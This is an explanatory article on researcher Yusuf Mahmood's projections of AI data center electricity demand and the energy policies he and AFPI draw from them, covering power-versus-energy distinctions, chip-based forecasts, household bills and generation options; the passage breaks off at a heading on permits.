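# Yusuf Mahmood on the electric power demands of AI growth

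## Who Yusuf Mahmood is and how AI's power needs are measured

Yusuf Mahmood is an AI policy researcher who runs the AI and emerging technology program at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Washington think tank aligned with President Trump. In early 2025, while he was finishing law school, he and two colleagues at the research institution RAND projected that AI data centers could need 68 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2027 and 327 gigawatts by 2030. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites the projection.

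Estimates like these matter because electricity may limit AI's growth. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) judged in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies could probably find the chips and money to keep enlarging their biggest installations at the recent pace until 2030, but that power would likely be the main constraint. Besides estimating the demand, Mahmood has advised the US government on how to meet it.

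### Career and works

Mahmood is from Baltimore and earned bachelor's degrees in economics and philosophy at the University of Maryland, College Park, according to the America First Policy Institute's staff page *Yusuf Mahmood*. He worked on AI policy as a law clerk for Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. He founded the Harvard AI Law and Policy Association at Harvard Law School, where he graduated in 2025. During his studies, he worked part-time at RAND on energy deregulation to support US leadership in AI.

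Mahmood joined the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) as policy director of its new AI team, which the institute announced on October 15, 2025 (America First Policy Institute, *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). His title has since become Director of AI and Emerging Technology, which appears in his June 2, 2026, statement on a presidential order (Mahmood, *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, 2026) and on AFPI's undated staff page. He also works on subjects other than energy, and in April 2026 he testified to a House committee about espionage (Mahmood, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026).

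His work on energy, in date order:

- Early 2025: Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (RAND), made the worldwide projection.
- March 26, 2025: Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues (2025), in *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production*, advised the White House science office on energy measures for its AI action plan.
- March 18, 2026: Mahmood (2026), in *The Data Center Water Use Hoax*, argued that data centers use little water and deserve faster permits.
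- April 4, 2026: Mahmood (2026), in *AI Water Use?*, put the same case in an op-ed for the website Townhall.
- August 21, 2026: Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador (2026), in *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity*, recalculated the American part of the projection with newer data and set out AFPI's electricity policy.

The 2025 projection's lead author, Konstantin Pilz, studies the hardware behind AI and has worked at RAND and Georgetown University. Its third author, Lennart Heim, also worked at RAND and has been affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI's growth.

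Mahmood's energy work comes from RAND, a nonprofit research institution, and AFPI, an advocacy institute. RAND states that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. Linda McMahon, Larry Kudlow and Brooke Rollins, all officials of Trump's first administration, founded AFPI in 2021 to advance "America First policies", according to Ballotpedia's *America First Policy Institute*. McMahon later became Education Secretary in his second administration. When AFPI launched the AI team, its chair, the former congressman Chris Stewart, said that its approach took inspiration from the administration's AI Action Plan. Mahmood's own statements are consistent with that approach. In Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI*, a statement put out on March 20, he commended the president's legislative framework for AI. An advocacy paper's calculations can be correct, but the 2026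 recalculation is part of an argument for building more gas, coal and nuclear plants, and a large number supports that argument.

### Power, energy and capacity

Forecasters of AI's electricity needs use two measures that newspapers often confuse. Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is the total it uses over a period of time, measured in watt-hours. A data center that draws one gigawatt (GW) continuously for a year, or 8,760 hours, uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on household bills. Dividing a year's terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives the average draw in gigawatts.

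Ellis and colleagues correctly distinguish power from energy in a box, but on the same page they say US data centers had 312.6 TWh of "power demand" in 2025, a figure they take from the Energy Institute. That figure is an amount of energy, equivalent to an average power draw of about 36 GW over the year.

A grid planner could not work out how much to build from an average of 36 GW, because the grid has to meet the highest draw as well as the typical one. Power capacity is the most that a data center is built to draw. Pilz and colleagues, who assembled a dataset of some 500 AI supercomputers, estimate peak power throughout and warn that average consumption is usually only a fraction of it. Where they had both figures for a machine, the peak was about 1.5 times the average recorded during a benchmark run, when the machine was under heavy load.

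Utilities use the inverse ratio, called the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. In their America First Policy Institute report, Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador cite a load factor of about 60% for the US power system as a whole, 82% for Dominion's large data centers in Virginia in 2024, and 80% as the figure Duke Energy uses in planning for new large customers. A peak 1.5 times the average corresponds to 67%, well below Dominion's figure. Both can be right, because the highest load a site reaches in practice may be lower than the theoretical maximum with every processor fully busy. Either way, data centers draw power much more steadily than households or offices.

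A load that is steady over a year can still vary from minute to minute. The same AFPI report cites a case in which a 450-megawatt AI training load dropped to 40 megawatts within 36 seconds. The case comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid.

Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and companies have mostly done it in very large data centers where the chips sit close together. The largest single campuses now draw more than a gigawatt, according to Ellis and colleagues. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, needs a huge amount of computing in total but can be spread over many sites. A forecast of the largest training run is therefore useful for judging whether one place can supply that much power. Mahmood and his co-authors forecast the demand of all AI data centers, which includes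 both training and inference and bears on the generating capacity of whole countries.

Inference also uses more electricity per question than it used to. Until late 2024, chatbots mostly wrote their answers directly. Reasoning models first generate a long stretch of text in the background, and coding tools generate even more, so the number of users alone is a poor guide to how much electricity companies use to serve them.

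### From chips to megawatts

Pilz and colleagues estimate the peak power of an AI data center by multiplying four numbers:

peak power = rated watts per chip × number of chips × server overhead × PUE

The rating is the chip's thermal design power, roughly the heat its cooling system must be able to remove. Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, network switches and storage around the AI chips. Pilz and colleagues set it at 2.03, based on the specifications of a server sold by the chip maker Nvidia. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the power entering the whole building divided by the power reaching the computers. It accounts for cooling and losses in power conversion, and a PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the power reached the computers. Specialized AI facilities averaged 1.14 in 2023, against 1.43 for all US data centers. For 2025, Pilz and colleagues extended the trend for all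 US data centers, assumed the gap would stay the same, and estimated 1.10 for AI facilities.

To estimate the power needs of a cluster of 100,000 chips, one can work out the wattage per chip from Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer known in March 2025. It belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and held 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate its peak power at 312 megawatts (MW; a thousand make a gigawatt). After accounting for their two overhead factors, that implies 700 watts per chip.

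| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 100,000 × 700 W | 70 MW |
| With the rest of the computing hardware | × 2.03 | 142 MW |
| With cooling and power conversion | × 1.10 | 156 MW |
| Energy in a year at constant full draw | 0.156 GW × 8.76 | 1.37 TWh |
| Energy in a year at an 80% load factor | × 0.80 | 1.10 TWh |

The AI chips use less than half of the power. Most of the rest goes to other computing hardware, and cooling and conversion add only 14 MW in this example.

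The last two rows show why it matters which power draw an author means. Pilz and colleagues compare Colossus to 250,000 US households by dividing its peak power by a household's average power. If Colossus ran at 80% of its peak, comparing average power for both would give about 200,000 households.

Mahmood used a simpler rule in his article on water. He wrote that Nvidia's newer B200 chip draws about 600 watts and that networking, cooling and other overhead roughly double the total, so AI data centers need roughly a kilowatt per operating chip. (Doubling 600 gives 1.2 kilowatts, so he rounded down.) By that rule the example cluster needs about 100 MW, over a third less than the 156 MW above. Perhaps he meant average draw rather than the rated maximum, since dividing 156 by 1.5, the ratio of peak to average, gives 104. But he was describing a different chip, and he did not specify which kind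 of draw he meant. For a million chips, the two estimates are 1 GW and about 1.6 GW.

The longer formula has weaknesses too. Pilz and colleagues apply the same 2.03 to every type of chip, though the hardware around the chips varies between designs. They had to estimate power this way for 85% of the systems in their dataset. For the other 15% they relied on owners' figures, some of which may cover the whole building and others only the computers. Where they could compare an owner's figure with their own estimate, the two were closely correlated, at 0.97. That is reassuring about the systems' relative sizes but less so about the absolute level, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were 20% too big.

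### Why power grows although chips improve

AI chips do more computing per watt every year, so one might expect their appetite for electricity to level off. For a long time something like that happened in data centers generally: better chips and a move from small server rooms to large, well-run facilities offset much of the growth in digital activity. Whether it happens depends on a ratio. Compute capacity is the number of operations a stock of chips can perform each second, and energy efficiency is the number of operations per second for each watt. Dividing the first by the second gives the watts. The same holds for growth rates:

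yearly growth in power = yearly growth in compute capacity ÷ yearly growth in efficiency

If capacity and efficiency both double, the ratio is 1 and power stays flat. If capacity grows faster than efficiency, power rises.

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 each year between 2019 and 2025, while their efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that power grew by a factor of 1.87 each year. This is consistent with the paper's separate estimate that power doubled each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.2. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because they calculated efficiency by dividing performance by power.

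The growth came from both more chips and more power per chip. The number of chips in a leading system rose 1.6-fold a year, as did the performance of each chip. Efficiency rose only 1.34-fold a year, so power per chip increased by about 19% a year (1.6 / 1.34 ≈ 1.19). Better buildings can do little to offset this. At a PUE of 1.10, eliminating all cooling and conversion losses would give a data center a one-time saving of about 9% of its power.

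The power needed for a single training run also depends on how long the run lasts. Compute capacity is a rate, but training compute is the total number of operations in a run, so a developer can perform the same total with fewer chips by taking longer. To estimate growth in power, Epoch AI therefore divides growth in training compute by growth in efficiency and growth in run length. The training compute of the largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and runs became about 1.4 times longer each year. Dividing 4.2 by 1.34 for efficiency and by 1.4 for run length gives 2.2, which matches the yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for the power of frontier training runs. Developers cannot keep lengthening runs indefinitely, because competitors will overtake a model that takes too long to train.

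People disagree about the two rates that go into the ratio and how long each will last, though nobody disputes the arithmetic. Small differences in these assumptions compound quickly. Power that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years. If it grows by a factor of 1.87 a year, it is about 23 times as large, and at a factor of 1.5 it is less than eight times as large.

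## The 2025 projection: 68 gigawatts by 2027 and 327 by 2030

In their RAND report, Pilz, Mahmood and Heim calculated how much power capacity all the world's AI data centers would need if chip factories kept expanding their output. They also calculated how much a single training run would need if developers kept increasing training compute at the recent pace. They argued that a shortage of power could push American AI companies to build abroad.

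### The worldwide total

AI data centers needed 0.4 GW of power capacity in 2020 and 4.3 GW in 2023, growth of about 2.2-fold a year. The ITU repeats these figures, credits them to analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, and describes them as American, but they are almost certainly worldwide. SemiAnalysis counted 3 GW of AI data centers in North America at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) also gives about 3 GW for the United States that year, and Ontiveros and Patel are among the analysts the ITU credits. If 4.3 GW is the world total, the American share was about 70%, which is plausible.

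Pilz, Mahmood and Heim estimated that AI data centers would need another 10 GW in 2025, for a total of 21 GW, which implies about 11 GW at the end of 2024. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, a March 2024 SemiAnalysis report, similarly forecast that AI would pass 10 GW by early 2025, though the agreement is weak support if the historical figures also came from SemiAnalysis.

| Year | Power capacity of AI data centers worldwide | Yearly growth since the previous row |
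|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.4 GW | |
| 2023 | 4.3 GW | 2.2-fold |
| 2025 | 21 GW | 2.2-fold |
| 2027 | 68 GW | 1.8-fold |
| 2030 | 327 GW | 1.7-fold |

Projected growth is slower after 2025 than before. The forecast is tied to the number of chips that factories could make. Extending the 2.2-fold rate would have given about 100 GW in 2027 and nearly 1,100 GW in 2030, compared with a capacity of around 1,200 GW for all the power plants in the United States.

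### How chip production drives the total

Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador write in their report for the America First Policy Institute that the 2025 projection combined expected chip production with efficiency trends. The projection relied on Epoch AI's estimate that chip production could grow by 30% to 100% a year through 2030 if demand kept rising.

Epoch AI derived that range mainly from two bottlenecks, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins a processor to its memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had recently expanded its packaging capacity by 30% to 100% a year and planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. Industry forecasts for high-bandwidth memory ran from 45% to 60% growth a year. Silicon wafers were less of a problem, since the two million H100 chips expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that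 type of wafer. These figures were good evidence for the next two years or so, but weaker evidence for the rest of the decade.

A simple model comes close to the RAND totals. Suppose that data centers add 10 GW in 2025, that each year's addition is larger than the last by a fixed percentage, and that nobody retires old chips. An increase of 68% a year then gives 66 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. This is a reconstruction from the published totals, and the authors may have reached them by another route, but 68% is near the middle of Epoch AI's range. The same model shows what the ends of the range would mean:

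| Yearly growth in new capacity | Total in 2027 | Total in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51 GW | 139 GW |
| 68% | 66 GW | 327 GW |
| 100% | 81 GW | 641 GW |

The total for 2027 changes fairly little with the growth rate, but by 2030 the high case is more than four times the low one, so 327 GW is best read as the middle of a very wide range. The assumption about old chips matters much less, because everything installed by the end of 2025 comes to 21 GW, about 6% of the 2030 figure.

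The central case, in which data centers add 134 GW in 2030 alone, can also be checked against chip production. At 1.56 kilowatts per chip, the figure for Colossus including all overhead, that would take about 86 million chips. Pilz and colleagues applied the 30% to 100% range to estimates of Nvidia's recent output and got between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips a year by 2030, so 86 million is possible but well above the low end. Newer chips draw more power, so fewer would be needed. SemiAnalysis expected some to be rated at up to 1,500 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and about 40 million 1,500-watt chips would be enough.

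Better efficiency does not necessarily lower this kind of forecast. Suppose a new chip does twice the computing for the same watts, and manufacturers still sell every chip they can make. Data centers then do twice the work with the same amount of power. More efficient chips would reduce total power demand only if customers bought fewer of them as a result, or if each chip drew less power.

The calculation also doesn't consider whether anyone can supply the power. Starting from the growth that utilities and analysts expected, Epoch AI's study estimated that American data centers would have roughly 30 GW available for AI in 2030. Three quarters of 327 GW, the share that Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador later assigned to the United States, is 245 GW. That is how much power the chips would require if companies installed them all, whereas Epoch AI's 30 GW is a deliberately cautious estimate of what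 the grid would provide.

### Utah, California and the world's data centers

According to RAND's February 2025 newsletter item *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?*, the 10 GW that AI was expected to add in 2025 is more than Utah's total power capacity. The comparison gives a sense of the pace, but it sets global growth against the capacity of one state with about 3.5 million people, and no single grid had to absorb the 10 GW.

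The 68 GW projected for 2027 was compared with California's total power capacity, which was 86 GW in 2022. The projection is about 79% of that. This compares the most that data centers would draw with the most that power plants could generate, and it probably understates how much electricity data centers would use relative to what California's plants produce. Power plants across the United States produced 477 GW on average in 2023, about 40% of their capacity. At that rate, California's plants would average 34 GW. Data centers with a capacity of 68 GW and a load factor of 80% would draw an average of 54 GW.

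RAND also called 68 GW "almost a doubling" of the 88 GW that all data centers required in 2022. The phrase makes sense if the 68 GW is added to the 2022 total, which gives 156 GW, or 1.8 times 88 GW. That sum leaves out any growth in non-AI data centers and counts the few AI data centers of 2022 twice. The baseline is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis put the world's data centers at 49 GW in 2023, counting only the power available to computing equipment, not cooling or conversion losses. Adding 68 GW to that figure would more than double it. By either measure, 327 GW would be several times the capacity of all data centers in the early 2020s.

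### One training run

The RAND report estimated that a single training run could need up to 1 GW at one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030 if training compute kept growing at its recent pace. The 8 GW is about 2% of the 327 GW projected worldwide for 2030, but a company would have to deliver all of it to one place.

Epoch AI had worked through a similar estimate in 2024, starting from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips:

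1. At 1,700 watts per chip with overhead, that run needed about 27 MW.
2. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much of it.
3. Chips would be four times as efficient by then, and a switch to less precise arithmetic would double the gain.
4. Runs would last three times as long.
5. Dividing 5,000 by 4 × 2 × 3 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is between 5 and 6 GW, which Epoch AI rounds to 6.

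Small changes in these assumptions would produce RAND's figure. For example, if runs became only twice as long, the same calculation would give 8.4 GW. Pilz and colleagues extended the trend in the power demand of the largest AI supercomputers and got 9 GW for 2030, which they described as matching the RAND estimate. Two of the RAND authors, Pilz and Heim, also worked on that study.

The 2028 figure fits less well, because 1 GW looks low for a trend that reaches 8 GW in 2030. That increase requires growth of about 2.8-fold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold that Epoch AI found for past training runs. Working back from 8 GW at the historical rate gives about 1.7 GW in 2028, and Pilz and colleagues projected 2 GW. Rounding may explain part of the difference.

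Developers can avoid drawing all this power in one place by spreading a training run over several sites. Training already divides the data into batches, and the chips process different parts of a batch at the same time. The model's parameters, the numbers it learns, change only after each batch. Data centers in different regions can therefore each process part of a batch, exchange results, and begin the next batch together.

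Distance slows the exchange, though probably not by enough to prevent it. Epoch AI considered sites joined by an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber and calculated a delay of 0.11 seconds per update, which would still allow about 240 million updates in 300 days. The volume of data is a bigger obstacle. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each exchange would take about five seconds through one of today's best network switches. Companies can shorten that by adding switches and fiber, at a modest cost compared with the chips. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. A later study listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page illustrates a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites, an average of a little over 0.8 GW each.

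Spreading a training run across several locations makes it easier to find sites and grid connections, but the run still needs 8 GW or slightly more, so the projected 327 GW does not fall.

### Why companies might build abroad

The RAND authors connected these numbers to American competitiveness. Their argument has four premises:

1. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute.
2. Data centers there cannot get enough power quickly enough.
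3. Companies that cannot get power at home may build in other countries.
4. Building abroad would put the American lead at risk and make it easier to steal intellectual property, such as the models themselves.

The think tank IFP had already raised a similar concern. It argued that staying at the forefront would likely require five-gigawatt clusters within five years, and doubted that the United States could build them that quickly.

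The best evidence for the 75% comes from a dataset that Pilz and colleagues published in April 2025, after the RAND report. By their count, American sites had about 75% of total AI supercomputer performance and Chinese sites about 15%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and they warn that adding a single system can significantly change the distribution. They trust the country shares more than their other breakdowns because they could check them against outside data. China's share had appeared higher in early 2022, at about 40%, although that may reflect gaps in the data. Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador describe the 75% in the RAND projection as an assumption that the United States will try to keep its share, so it does not follow from the forecast of chip production.

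The evidence that grid connections are slow is solid. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reproduces key findings from the RAND report, including waits of four to seven years for a connection in regions such as Virginia. The findings also list disputes over transmission lines that cross several states, local permits for backup generators, and environmental commitments that restrict which power sources companies can use. This doesn't prove that a company has to leave the country. It may find another state with spare capacity, or build its own power plant, as xAI did when it brought in truck-mounted gas turbines for Colossus.

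Whether companies would go abroad is the least certain step. RAND's evidence was that they were "exploring expansion" in countries with more available power and faster permits. SemiAnalysis gave reasons to expect most of them to stay. Industrial electricity cost 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States, against about 18 cents in the European Union. Energy is cheap in the Gulf, but data centers there were still small. The firm expected the United Arab Emirates to have 330 MW by 2026 and Saudi Arabia to reach 530 MW within a few years. Those figures reflected plans as of March 2024, and a few large projects could change them quickly.

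The price of electricity may not matter much, however. A gigawatt data center with an 80% load factor uses about 7 TWh a year, so paying European prices would add roughly $700 million to its annual bill. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year. A company facing a wait of several years at home would pay the extra. This supports RAND's emphasis on delays, provided that the foreign site is faster and the company cannot avoid the wait by using its own generators.

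The danger to the American lead depends on what counts as having compute. Pilz and colleagues count machines by location, but an American company could own a data center in the Gulf and rent it to customers in California. They also point out that the United States controls much of the supply chain for AI chips and could refuse to sell them to a country that threatened its position. They expected it to lead for at least another six years, though power was the first challenge they listed. According to the RAND report, countries with more compute can use AI on a larger scale, with possible economic and military benefits. A host government can gain some leverage over machines on its territory, but how much depends on contracts, export rules and who operates the site, none of which the 75% figure covers.

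According to the RAND paper, sophisticated cyberattacks can be expected at any site with advanced models, and the risk of theft rises significantly outside the United States because oversight there is limited. That judgment is reasonable, but the key findings don't quantify the risk, and a well-guarded foreign data center could be safer than a poorly guarded American one.

### A conditional forecast

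The RAND report projected that AI data centers would need 68 GW in 2027 if the exponential growth in chip supply continued. Its training estimate assumes that training compute keeps growing as it has. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs but demand for inference kept chip factories busy, the total could still reach 327 GW without any 8 GW run.

Others often left out these conditions when they repeated the numbers. RAND's own newsletter kept the word "could" but gave the worldwide figures without mentioning chip supply. TweakTown, a technology news site, included the condition in its article, but the summary at the top refers to "predictions of 68GW by 2027 and 327GW by 2030". Its headline also gives 10 GW as the total for 2025, when that was the amount added that year and the total was 21 GW.

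The ITU changed the meaning differently, writing that data centers may need up to 327 GW, "driven by continued exponential growth" in chip supply and training. This presents the growth that RAND had assumed as an established cause, and a central estimate as an upper limit. In the same sentence, the ITU called the projected demand comparable to the capacity of states like California. That is roughly true of 68 GW, but 327 GW is almost four times California's capacity.

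Ellis, Mahmood and Salvador were more careful in 2026. They stated two assumptions, that demand for AI compute would keep growing exponentially and that the stock of chips would grow in line with production trends. They called these assumptions "not inevitable" but reasonable for at least the next few years, and described the US figures of 51 GW in 2027 and 245 GW in 2030 as illustrative.

A power shortage could itself stop the growth that the projection assumes. If companies cannot connect new chips, they will eventually order fewer, and the worldwide total will fall short of 327 GW even if RAND correctly estimated how much power the chips would have needed.

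## The energy policy Mahmood drew from the forecast

When RAND publicized the projection in February 2025, it suggested simpler permits for power plants and transmission lines, along with more research. The next month, Mahmood and four RAND colleagues sent the White House science office a public comment on how to supply the power. They called energy capacity key to faster AI progress and to American competitiveness. The comment's abstract refers to the highest-priority actions for increasing capacity but doesn't list them.

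The White House published its AI action plan in July 2025. The plan recommended exempting data centers from some environmental reviews, preventing the "premature decommissioning" of power plants, and using backup generators to support the grid at peak times, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The RAND comment was one submission to a public consultation, so its influence on the plan is hard to judge.

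The RAND abstract is about capacity and competitiveness. The report Mahmood wrote with Ellis and Salvador for AFPI in August 2026 keeps both aims, adds the protection of household bills, and favors coal, gas, nuclear, hydroelectric and geothermal plants over wind and solar.

### Who pays for new plants

AFPI's first principle is that large customers should pay for the infrastructure they make necessary. AFPI wants states to turn the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 into law. Under the pledge, AI companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need. A company could do this by financing its own plant, contracting with a developer for a new one, or paying a utility to add capacity.

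A utility risks building for a customer who never arrives. Moody's Ratings expects data centers to need 45 GW of new generation through 2030 at a cost of $110 billion, or about $2.4 billion per gigawatt, according to The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars). Suppose a utility with a million customers spends $1.2 billion on a 500-megawatt plant for a data center, and the company then cancels. If regulators let the utility recover the cost from everyone else, each customer owes $1,200 plus interest, spread over many years.

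AFPI proposes contract terms that put this risk on the company. A minimum bill makes the company pay for the capacity it reserved even if it uses less. A long contract keeps it paying while the utility recovers its investment, and collateral posted in advance protects the utility if the company goes bankrupt or cancels. AFPI also wants Congress to direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to adopt rules that assign costs to whoever causes them. In June 2026, FERC had already ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their terms for large users.

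These terms work best for costs that a regulator can trace to one customer, such as building a substation. They do less to limit market prices. If a large data center competes for a limited supply of existing generation, every buyer in the region may pay more, and a minimum bill would not reimburse them. AFPI's requirement that large customers bring additional supply would help, provided the new plant is running by the time the data center opens.

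### Do data centers raise household bills?

AFPI says the evidence does not show that data centers are currently a major cause of higher residential rates. It cites S&P Global, which reached that conclusion for US states, and a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, which pointed instead to causes such as grid investment and renewable energy mandates. Researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute and the software company Watershed found that data centers had slightly lowered prices. They estimate that between 2015 and 2024, each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity reduced the average residential price by about 0.4%, probably because a grid has large fixed costs that a big new customer helps to pay.

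Forecasts are less reassuring. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Virginia's legislature which found that data center growth could cost typical households an extra $37 a month. It also cites a national projection of increases of up to 57% in some regions by 2030.

Both sets of findings could be right. A utility with spare capacity can serve a new customer cheaply, but the cost rises once it has to build more. Most of AFPI's evidence comes from years when many grids still had spare capacity. Comparisons between states have another weakness. Companies prefer to build where electricity is cheap, so low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them. Some of AFPI's other examples are estimates by utilities, which have an interest in signing data center contracts. DTE Energy, for example, estimates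 that such contracts will cut residential rates by 8%.

Residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly tracking it since 2019. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, attribute the increases to several regional pressures, not to demand alone. Millican, Arent and Sandalow (2026), in *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*, list slow permitting, poorly designed incentives for utilities, and the costs of storms and wildfires. Both papers come from Columbia University and received support from Google's philanthropic arm, but their findings agree with those of the Berkeley and Brattle study. AFPI's claim holds up fairly well for the recent past but is much weaker for the next few years, which is presumably why AFPI recommends protecting customers now.

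### Firm power and solar with batteries

AFPI's case for firm power begins with data centers' steady demand. Grid planners rate a plant by its effective load carrying capability, the extra demand it lets the grid serve without making shortages more likely. In Texas, the ratings for periods at risk of shortages ranged from 2% to 36% of maximum output for solar plants and from 8% to 34% for wind.

AFPI therefore wants firm plants to move through the interconnection queue faster. It also proposes a rule to keep existing plants open if closing them would leave the grid short of power. For new plants, it proposes quicker permits on old industrial sites, which often still have transmission lines and water.

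RAND researchers support using existing power assets. In *To Meet AI Energy Demands* (2025), RAND estimated that delaying half of planned gas and coal retirements could preserve 22 GW, though it also asked planners to weigh the environmental and health effects. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) called existing assets the most practical near-term source of capacity. They estimated that the Rockport plant in Indiana could provide 4.2 GW of firm capacity by 2030. They rated the potential of the Portsmouth site in Ohio, which AFPI presents as a model, as medium and said federal investment could raise it to high.

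The case against solar is weaker, because the Texas ratings are for solar and wind without batteries. Batteries can store the midday surplus for the evening, and RAND estimated that adding them to all solar and wind projects could provide up to 30 GW more between 2025 and 2030.

Newkirk and colleagues tested whether solar and batteries could run an AI data center without a grid connection. They modeled campuses across the continental United States and held solar, gas and grid designs to the same reliability standard. Solar was rarely the cheapest per kilowatt-hour. But gas turbines have waiting lists of four to seven years, and when the researchers included the value of the computing a company loses while it waits, solar panels and batteries wired for direct current, which avoids some conversion losses, were the cheapest option in 85% of locations. When they assumed gas plants could arrive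 sooner, the figure fell to 55%.

Getting power quickly from solar is expensive. Direct current saved an average of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18%, which implies a cost of roughly 41 cents, about five times the 8.3 cents that SemiAnalysis gave for American industrial power. For a gigawatt data center using 7 TWh a year, the difference is about $2.3 billion annually. A company earning the $10 billion to $12 billion that Pandey and colleagues estimated for a gigawatt could afford that, but the case for solar would weaken if AI revenue per chip fell sharply.

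Neil Chatterjee, who chaired FERC during Trump's first term and now works for a clean energy company, holds that only solar and batteries combined with existing gas "peaker" plants can meet near-term demand, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Trump’s former FERC chair*. Forecasters expect a mixture. The consulting firm ICF expects mainly solar and storage to be added to the country's power supply as a whole by 2030, according to Howland (2026), *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*, while Moody's expects gas to provide more than 30 of the 45 GW built for data centers. AFPI's preference for firm plants makes most sense for the 2030s, when turbines ordered now will have arrived.

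### Could flexible demand replace new plants?

A grid needs enough power plants for its busiest hours, and at most other times some of them are idle. If a data center agrees to draw less during the busiest hours, a utility may be able to connect it before building anything. The Council on Foreign Relations has published a version of this proposal in which data centers would cut their power by an average of 25% for two hours at a time, for fewer than 200 hours a year. For a data center that otherwise runs at full power, the cuts would total less than 0.6% of its annual electricity use.

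AFPI accepts such agreements case by case but calls them "a suboptimal general solution". It quotes the independent market monitor for PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. The monitor argues that PJM lacks the dispatchable capacity to serve large new data centers reliably and that reducing demand is no substitute for more plants. AFPI also stresses reliability. Some computing customers demand 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

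But that standard applies to the computers, not the grid connection. A data center can keep every chip running by switching to batteries or its own generators. Some work can also wait, and developers save their progress regularly during training, so a planned power reduction need not erase much of it.

The monitor's objection is harder to answer, because flexibility depends on having spare capacity at other times, and enough data centers running around the clock would use it up. Howland reports ICF's view that neither PJM nor the Texas grid has spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027. ICF still recommends demand response, the industry's term for these arrangements, because it can reduce how much utilities have to build. Gaster (2025), in *The United States Needs Data Centers, and Data Centers Need Energy*, likewise wants to get more from the existing grid while developers build new plants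 and lines. A 25% cut for a few hours can give a region several years to build, but a gigawatt campus would still need power for the rest of the year.

AFPI's own proposals include a kind of flexibility. AFPI wants clear rules for cutting a customer's power when the customer has promised to bring its own supply and that supply fails.

### Plants behind the meter

AFPI prefers that data centers build their own generation, and distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, an islanded plant serves its customer with no connection to the grid, so other customers don't pay for it and aren't affected if it fails. AFPI wants the federal government to confirm that such plants are not public utilities, which would exempt them from much federal regulation. Utah and New Hampshire have passed laws that AFPI recommends as models.

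The second arrangement keeps the grid connection, which lets the data center sell surplus power and draw on the grid when its own plant breaks down. Because other customers share the risk, AFPI would require the company to show that its supply is available at the most dangerous hours, pay for all the grid upgrades it makes necessary, post collateral, and send the grid operator live operating data.

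Companies have strong reasons to build their own plants. Wilden (2026) reports in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* that Bank of America analysts project data center demand will exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. But a private plant needs much of the same scarce equipment as a public one. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) treats equipment shortages as a risk both on the grid and behind the meter. Some companies unable to get enough grid power have installed groups of small gas engines, which *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* (Mural, Pherwani and colleagues, 2026) describes as inefficient.

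### Permits and lawsuits

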